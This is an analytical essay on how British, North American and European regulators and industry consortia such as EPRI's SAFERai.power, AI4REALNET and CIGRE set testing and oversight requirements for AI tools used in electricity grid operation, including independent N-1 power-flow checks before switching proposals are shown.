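NESO's licence requires it to follow the Security and Quality of Supply Standard, which sets out the failures the grid must withstand. On much of the high-voltage grid, these include the loss of any single circuit and the loss of both circuits on one line of towers. A gate that checked only for single failures (N-1) would be too weak there.

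The four parallel lines in the earlier example carry 1,400 MW in total, with a limit of 500 MW each, and are N-1 secure. But if two share towers and fail together, the remaining two carry 700 MW each, above their limit. Where the double-circuit rule applies, NESO would have to deal with this risk before considering any AI proposal to open another line.

As in North America, NESO has to meet the security standard whether it uses a conventional program, an AI model or an engineer's judgement.

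### Ofgem's guidance on AI

In its call for evidence, Ofgem (2024) reported that an initial review had found existing regulation adequate for AI in the energy sector. Ofgem still saw value in guidance and published a first version in May 2025. The second version, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (Ofgem, 2026), is dated 13 May 2026.

The guidance aims for AI use that is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Ofgem asks companies to set up clear governance and accountability, assess and reduce risks, and have the necessary skills. The 2026 version adds a practice on organisation-level explainability, in proportion to the use. Ofgem describes all this as good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it. A company that ignores the guidance does not automatically break its licence, but it might find it harder to defend itself if an AI tool then caused a breach.

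In its response to Ofgem's draft, the trade association Energy UK (2025) asked for even the good practice to be less specific. It objected to the expectation that companies would appoint an AI officer, and it asked Ofgem to replace phrases such as "should be" with "could be" and to draw more on the industry's experience. The objection to a fixed job title is reasonable, because a control room manager may be better placed than a separate AI officer to stop a tool. But someone needs the authority to stop it, and softer wording makes that requirement easier to overlook.

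Ofgem also uses its AI Reg Lab to talk to companies about practical problems. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) reports that participants in the February 2026 session emphasised governance and assurance throughout an AI system's life, including in critical national infrastructure. They also wanted secure design to cover threats specific to AI. A later session covered investment decisions. Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) on that session calls for an auditable record of how a company produced and used AI output, and advises against relying on a recommendation for a major investment if nobody can explain or challenge it.

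That advice suits an investment plan, which staff can examine for months. A control room operator with six minutes can't question every step of a model's reasoning, but can see whether an independent AC power flow confirms the result. Developers can examine the reasoning afterwards. For real-time tools, a quick check of a proposal is probably more useful than a long explanation of it.

Britain's position could still change. In June 2026 Ofgem asked companies how they gain "appropriate confidence" in AI systems for tasks such as system balancing. The answers will help it decide whether more guidance is needed, according to SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026). In April, the white paper *How can the energy sector leverage AI to deliver consumer benefits?* (2026) reported that the government was also reviewing AI in electricity networks and expected to publish an AI strategy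 in autumn 2026.

### The case for leaving the method open

Duties that concern results have the practical advantage of covering every cause of failure. An overloaded line is the same problem whether the plan came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or an engineer. A rule that required extra tests only for AI could encourage a company to keep a worse conventional tool.

AI is also difficult to define. New York's order covers machine-based systems that pursue goals set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence their surroundings. A conventional contingency analysis program predicts overloads, so it might count as AI. The first version of the British guidance, Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), refers to tasks that usually require human intelligence. Computers have done contingency analysis for decades, so the same program would probably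 not count in Britain.

Detailed rules can also become outdated before they take effect. If NERC began to draft a rule now and worked at the pace of the data centre standards, the rule would reach FERC in spring 2029. By then, it might require tests for a type of model that vendors no longer sell.

### The case for rules specific to AI

The main weakness of a duty based on results is that regulators usually discover a bad tool only after it has done harm. A clean record gives little reassurance, because by the 3/n rule, five years without a serious breach are still compatible with 0.6 breaches a year, or one every 20 months. To keep dangerous tools out, a regulator has to look at evidence from before release, which the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

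AI also creates problems that older rules were not written to handle. For example, NERC's change controls do not fully cover retrained models, as Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* also points out. The operating standards do not clearly require a company to repeat its performance tests after a vendor's update.

Knuckey (2026), in *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid*, argues that the industry needs to define "reliable AI" soon. Her column proposes four requirements, which came up repeatedly in her interviews:

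- The same question under the same conditions gets the same answer.
- Answers rest on structured knowledge of the equipment and procedures.
- The system admits when it doesn't know.
- Operators can trace a recommendation back to its sources.

Most of the people she quotes work for GlobalLogic or Hitachi Energy, which have a commercial interest in such systems. The requirements are still useful because a TSO can test them. For example, it could ask a language assistant the same question 100 times, or ask about a substation that doesn't exist.

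One of her examples also shows why these requirements are not enough. In a demonstration, an operator told an AI system to open a disconnector, a switch that is generally not designed to interrupt a large current. The system refused because a circuit breaker had to open first. It had taken this rule from the utility's written procedures, so no software engineer had to code it. But a system that misread a procedure could apply the wrong rule consistently and cite a genuine document for it. Someone who knows the substation would need to approve the extracted rules before the system enforced them.

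### A rule based on what the software does

The argument for requiring evidence before release is convincing, but it applies to any software that can lead operators into a dangerous action. A conventional optimiser with a faulty grid model can do as much damage as a neural network. It would therefore make sense to base rules on what a tool does and its possible consequences, so that regulators would not need to define AI.

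NERC could extend TOP-010's duties on the quality of analysis to all software that proposes or carries out control actions on the transmission grid. Companies would have to set acceptance criteria before release, show operators when a result is unreliable, and repeat the relevant tests after any change that could alter the software's proposals. Ofgem could ask for the same evidence through licence conditions or guidance.

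Companies might still choose criteria that are too easy to meet. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring a few common tests, such as running the software with missing measurements, running it on unfamiliar grid layouts and comparing it with the existing method. Companies could then add tests for their own grids. A small utility with a simple forecasting tool should not have to produce the same evidence as an operator whose software can switch lines across a region.

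## How industry consortia set shared requirements

Regulators in Europe, North America and Great Britain mostly leave operators to choose their own tests for AI tools. Many operators now do part of this work in consortia, where companies and researchers share the cost of writing requirements, templates and test software.

### Why operators pool the work

Few grid operators have enough people who understand both AI and power systems. PJM abandoned a promising model because nobody had time to maintain it. POWER reports on an October 2025 survey of more than 160 executives at utilities and at oil, gas and renewable energy companies. AI was a strategic focus for 96% of them, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of introducing it.

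EPRI, a US non-profit energy research organisation, proposes in *Open Power AI Consortium Member Benefits and Expectations* that each utility try one or two uses of AI while its peers try others. This saves effort, though a tool that works on one grid still needs tests on another.

Operators also have few incidents to learn from, since no TSO appears to have publicly documented one caused by an AI tool. Suppose one TSO runs a tool for 100 congested days without a dangerous proposal. The 3/n rule then puts the failure rate below 3% of such days. Ten TSOs with the same record on the same version would have 1,000 days between them, which would lower the bound to 0.3%. The 0.3% bound holds only if their grids are similar enough and the days are independent, which they wouldn't be if one storm crossed all ten grids.

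A vendor that sells the same product to 30 operators may have to answer 30 different questionnaires about it. The grids are also connected, so a bad switching decision in one country can overload a line in the next. The neighbouring TSO has little influence over how the tool was tested unless the two TSOs have agreed on minimum testing requirements.

### How a shared requirement becomes binding

A consortium's document binds nobody until someone with power over a tool adopts it. For example, a consortium might require that a switching proposal reach the operator's screen only after an AC power flow, run outside the AI model, shows that the proposal creates no new violation at N-0 or N-1. This requirement could become binding in five ways.

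| Route | How the N-1 check would enter | Who could enforce it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislators add it to existing duties on grid security or high-risk AI | Regulators and courts | Current EU law does not prescribe a check before display |
| Reliability standard | NERC writes it into a standard and FERC approves it | NERC, its regional entities and FERC | Drafting takes years, and the standard does not bind vendors |
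| Purchase contract | The TSO puts it in the specification and the acceptance test | The TSO, by refusing the product or withholding payment | The TSO can waive it to meet a deadline |
| Grant agreement | The project promises a tool that includes the check | The funder, by withholding or recovering money | It does not bind later users of the tool |
| Operator's procedures | The release rule forbids any display of unchecked proposals | The control room manager and internal auditors | Managers can change the rule |

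A purchase contract is probably the fastest way to make a vendor build the check, but a vendor could pass an acceptance test made up only of safe plans without a working check. The TSO should include plans that look safe at N-0 but fail at N-1, such as opening one of the four parallel lines in the earlier example. It should also test what happens when the power flow finds no solution and when the checking software is offline. The product passes only if it withholds the proposal in all of these cases and gives the reason.

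The contract does not restrain the TSO's own staff. If the project manager who bought the tool can also agree to switch the check off, the gate is not binding. The TSO therefore also needs its own procedure requiring someone outside the project to approve any exception.

The shared requirements must also allow for local rules. In Great Britain, for example, the check would have to cover the loss of two circuits on the same towers where the security standard requires it. Each operator could supply its own list of contingencies, but all operators would have to run the calculation outside the model.

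A voluntary document can also gain influence without anyone formally adopting it. As of August 2026, no US state utility commission had issued formal guidance on AI in utility operations, according to Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026). New York's commission plans to compare utilities' policies with commonly accepted frameworks, so a framework that most utilities follow could become what a regulator expects. According to the same article, NERC considers whether a company had a compliance programme when it sets penalties, so a company that had ignored a widely used framework might find its programme harder to defend after an accident.

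### SAFERai.power

EPRI (2026) launched SAFERai.power on 6 August to develop a common way of judging whether an AI system is ready for use in a power company. The launch announcement lists 28 founding members:

- 20 utilities and other power companies, among them Duke Energy, Exelon and Con Edison
- PJM and the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO), which run large regional grids
- NERC
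- five technology companies, including Microsoft and NVIDIA.

EPRI counts regulators among the founders, but the list contains no state or federal regulatory commission. The president of the association of state utility regulators welcomed the initiative in a statement. NERC's presence matters more, because NERC enforces reliability standards and could later draw on the work. NERC has not publicly committed to turning the framework into a standard.

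SAFERai.power grew out of the larger Open Power AI Consortium, which EPRI launched in 2025. The consortium has more than 250 member organisations, over 120 of them utilities, according to Bolo AI (2026), a vendor that joined in June. According to EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium*, it collects data, builds AI models for the power industry and runs a sandbox for testing them before deployment. SAFERai.power is meant to supply the risk assessment for such tools.

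EPRI's *SAFERai.power* sets a two-year membership commitment and an annual fee of $40,000 for large organisations, $25,000 for medium ones and $15,000 for small ones. Each member also contributes about 80 hours of expert time. If all 28 founders pay the standard fees, EPRI will collect between $840,000 and $2.24 million over the two years. Their combined 2,240 hours equal little more than one person's full-time work for a year, so EPRI's staff will probably have to do much of the drafting.

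EPRI's plan has four phases:

1. **Months 1–6:** the structure of the evidence file, an approach to classifying risk, and guidance on autonomy.
2. **Months 7–12:** test protocols, a prototype register of AI systems, and pilot evaluations.
3. **Months 13–18:** version 1.0 of the framework, with templates for safety cases.
4. **2028:** the complete open-source toolkit.

If month 1 was August 2026, version 1.0 of the framework would appear between August 2027 and January 2028. As of early December 2026, EPRI appears to have published only a description of the project, its fees and its timetable. A TSO that wants to release a tool in summer 2027 will need its own criteria.

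The framework is voluntary. EPRI presents it as a way to apply existing rules and standards, including the AI Act, NERC's cybersecurity standards and ISO/IEC 42001, not to replace them.

### One file, two kinds of evidence

The AI System Risk File will be the central document and the minimum evidence for any significant AI use. It will cover the tool's purpose, the origin of its data, its capabilities and limits, its autonomy and human oversight, and its test results. It will also record the conditions of use, monitoring, incidents and the changes that trigger a new assessment.

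EPRI separates the provider's evidence about the product from the deployer's evidence about how one company uses it. These are also the AI Act's terms for the two roles. For the hypothetical switching tool, the file might contain the following:

| Subject | Evidence from the vendor | Evidence from the TSO |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.3 and its known faults | Proof that version 2.3 is the one installed |
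| Performance | Results on standard test grids | Results on 600 congested situations from its own grid |
| Limits | The tool ignores short-circuit currents | The separate study that covers them |
| Access | The connections the product needs | The permissions it actually has |
| People | Training material | Results of an exercise with planted errors |
| Failure | Support hours and update policy | A timed drill of the fallback |

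This separation is the most useful idea in the plan because a vendor can honestly report good results for a read-only tool that a TSO later makes dangerous by connecting it to live controls. The vendor would prepare its half once for all customers, but each TSO would still have to write its own half.

The file would only partly solve the record-keeping problem that Wilden reports. It could show which version the TSO approved and why, but reconstructing a particular decision would still require detailed logs.

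EPRI names four levels of autonomy: advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. It has not yet published definitions. Judging by the names, the switching recommender would be advisory, and a voltage controller that acts within preset limits would have guarded autonomy.

Safeguards are to become stronger with the severity of the possible consequences and with the tool's access to systems, authority to change them and operational reach. A recommender could therefore face strict requirements even at the lowest level of autonomy if its advice could have serious consequences. None of these factors directly measures how often operators accept bad advice, so it would be useful for EPRI to measure this in its pilot evaluations.

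### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

AI4REALNET, whose test protocol uses the Grid2Op simulator, began with a fixed set of partners and funding from the EU and the Swiss government. The TSOs RTE and TenneT work on the project with researchers and operators of other infrastructure. Bessa, in *AINETUS*, puts the budget at almost €4 million for October 2023 to March 2027.

The partners decide the technical content within the terms of their grant. The EU can require them to do the work they promised, but the grant agreement gives it no power to make a TSO use the results or to stop one from using them badly. CORDIS lists public results such as use cases and a position paper.

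The project has released its electricity software as AINETUS. The package includes AI agents that recommend switching and redispatch, an interface for operators, and a function that predicts when an agent is likely to fail. This warning could be valuable, but it is a prediction, so it can't replace a power flow check that works independently of the agent.

LF Energy, the open-source foundation that hosts Grid2Op, now hosts AINETUS too. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* explains that this separates the software from any single owner and should keep it maintained after the EU project ends. Maintenance will still depend on organisations paying people to do it.

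LF Energy's *AINETUS* lists the AINETUS project at Sandbox, LF Energy's entry stage. To enter Sandbox, a project needs a charter, a check of its software licences and the approval of LF Energy's technical council. LF Energy's *Project Lifecycle* sets stricter conditions for later stages. Early Adoption requires at least two independent users who run the software in production or plan to. Graduated status requires contributors from at least three organisations, with none responsible for more than half.

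These rules protect well against software that is abandoned or depends on one company. They do not require testing on a simulated grid, so "Graduated" status does not establish that software is safe for a TSO's control room. LF Energy recommends validating agents in Grid2Op before operational use, but this is not mandatory.

Open-source software also removes one of the five routes. A TSO that downloads a tool has no vendor whose payment it can withhold and no contractual acceptance test, so it has to write the N-1 check into its own procedures or into a contract with whichever company installs and supports the software. The advantage is speed. LF Energy reports that TenneT took five months to go from project start to production with open-source software, less time than a typical tender takes.

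### CIGRE's working groups

CIGRE, the association of power-system engineers, produces guidance through temporary groups of volunteers. Its committee on system operation, whose members come mainly from TSOs, set up a group on AI in early 2022. The group finished a technical brochure, *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, in mid-2024. The brochure lists 27 members from 18 countries.

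The group surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, about their uses of AI and the obstacles they faced. It also questioned five system operators and one vendor in more detail and reviewed published research. From these sources it chose five uses to study, including congestion management, alarm management and grid stability assessment.

This breadth is the main strength of CIGRE's method, because a practice that suits only one country's grid is unlikely to pass such a review. The method is also slow. The survey ended in early 2023, so its data on AI use are more than three years old. CIGRE can't make anyone follow the brochure, but an engineer can cite it when arguing for a safeguard that managers would prefer to skip.

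The groups are less independent than they appear. Ricardo Bessa coordinates AI4REALNET, presented AINETUS to LF Energy and was secretary of the CIGRE group. Sjoerd Kop, one of the developers of GridOptions, was also a member of the CIGRE group. The overlap helps good ideas spread in a small field, but it makes agreement between a CIGRE brochure and an AI4REALNET document weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups.

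| | Who decides | Who pays | What is public | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFERai.power | EPRI and the founding members | Members, through fees and staff time | Plan and fees, with an open-source toolkit due in 2028 | Membership terms only |
| AI4REALNET | Project partners, within the grant | The EU and Switzerland | Many reports and the software | The funder can enforce the grant's terms |
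| AINETUS | Its contributors, with LF Energy's council deciding its stage | Contributors and LF Energy | The code | The software licence and LF Energy's project rules |
| CIGRE's AI group | Volunteer experts under a committee | Largely members and their employers | A summary of the brochure | Nothing |

### Vendors who help to write the tests

Microsoft and NVIDIA could sell products that customers will judge by SAFERai.power's tests, so they have an interest in tests that their products pass or that smaller competitors can't afford. EPRI lists "market opportunities" among the Open Power AI Consortium's benefits for large technology companies. EPRI also built the consortium's first AI models with two members, NVIDIA and Articul8, according to Latitude Media's *EPRI launches consortium to wrangle the wild west*.

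Question format can greatly change a language model's test score. EPRI's *Open Power AI Consortium Member Representative Committee Meeting* (2025) gives scores for four models on questions about power systems. With web search, all four scored 88% on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions they scored between 52% and 67%. Operators' questions to an assistant in a control room are rarely multiple-choice. Newer models have since replaced these four, but format still matters, because a vendor that could choose it could add 21 to 36 points to its score.

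EPRI responds that higher fees buy no extra influence and that every member has equal access to the work. Power companies also outnumber technology companies four to one among the founders. This is only partly reassuring, because a utility that has already bought a tool would also be embarrassed if it failed, and so may want a lenient test as much as the vendor does.

Excluding vendors would also have a drawback, because they know best how their products fail. It would be better to let them propose tests but not set the pass mark, which operators could do. A laboratory with no product to sell could then run the tests on cases the vendors have never seen. Idaho National Laboratory's test grid is one possible site. Some vendors may welcome the help, since Huffman reports a gap in their own methods.

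Operators can also have conflicts of interest. RTE contributes to AINETUS and had a voting representative on the LF Energy council that considered hosting it (LF Energy, 2026). The council's minutes record that an online vote would follow, but not who took part. The stakes were low because the vote was about hosting, not safety. In a vote on a safety test, members with a direct interest should declare it and abstain.

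The same minutes begin with a notice on competition law, because LF Energy's members include competitors. Operators in a consortium can agree on how to test a product, but an agreement to boycott vendors whose products fail could be illegal. Each operator should therefore decide for itself whether to buy.

### When a template becomes paperwork

A company can complete every section of a risk file and still know little about its tool. Under "limitations", for example, a vendor might write that results depend on data quality, which is true of all software and therefore uninformative. SAFERai.power's toolkit could make such files easier to produce, because it will use a language model to help collect evidence and draft documents, and the model can write fluent text whether or not a test supports it.

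EPRI plans to keep people in charge of important decisions and to scale the assessment to the risk, so a small forecasting tool should need less evidence than one that proposes switching. These safeguards are sensible, and a further one would be to require a reproducible result for each claim in the file. For example, to support a claim that a tool performs an N-1 check, the file would have to identify the software version, the list of contingencies and the test cases so that another engineer could rerun the tests.

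Reviewers could also check whether the process affects decisions. If a company has completed 40 risk files and has never delayed, restricted or rejected a tool, it probably isn't using the files to make decisions, though its tools may all be excellent.

### Shared tools and shared faults

Some consortia share AI models as well as tests. The US Department of Energy has awarded $14.2 million for a three-year project to build a general AI model of the electric grid, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. The project is part of GridFM, an effort with contributions from more than 150 organisations. Fraunhofer's *AI.Grids* describes a European initiative to train open models on data from several grid operators.

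When operators share a model, their failures can coincide, even if the model does not necessarily fail more often. Suppose ten operators each have a tool with a 1% chance of giving dangerous advice during a storm. If the tools fail independently, the chance that three or more give dangerous advice in the same storm is about 0.01%. If all ten operators use one model with a fault that affects them all, that chance is 1%, nearly 90 times as high. Neighbouring operators normally help each other in an emergency, but they could hardly do so if they had all just followed the same bad advice.

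But a shared tool also has more users to find its faults, and one correction can reach all of them. Ten separate tools would need ten teams, and operators began cooperating because such teams were scarce. Without a good shared tool, a small operator may have only a poor one of its own.

Operators can keep much of the benefit of a shared AI model and reduce the risk by checking its recommendations separately. For example, two neighbours that use the same recommender can each run the N-1 calculation with their own power flow program and grid model. Operators can also stagger updates so that a new fault does not reach every user on the same day. If one operator runs the new version in shadow mode two weeks before the rest, the others may hear about a fault before it reaches them.

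If the common protocol leaves something out, such as short-circuit currents, every operator that relies on it may miss the same danger. Each TSO should therefore add test cases from its own grid. It should also send the consortium any dangerous proposal that passed the common tests, so that the next version of the protocol includes it.
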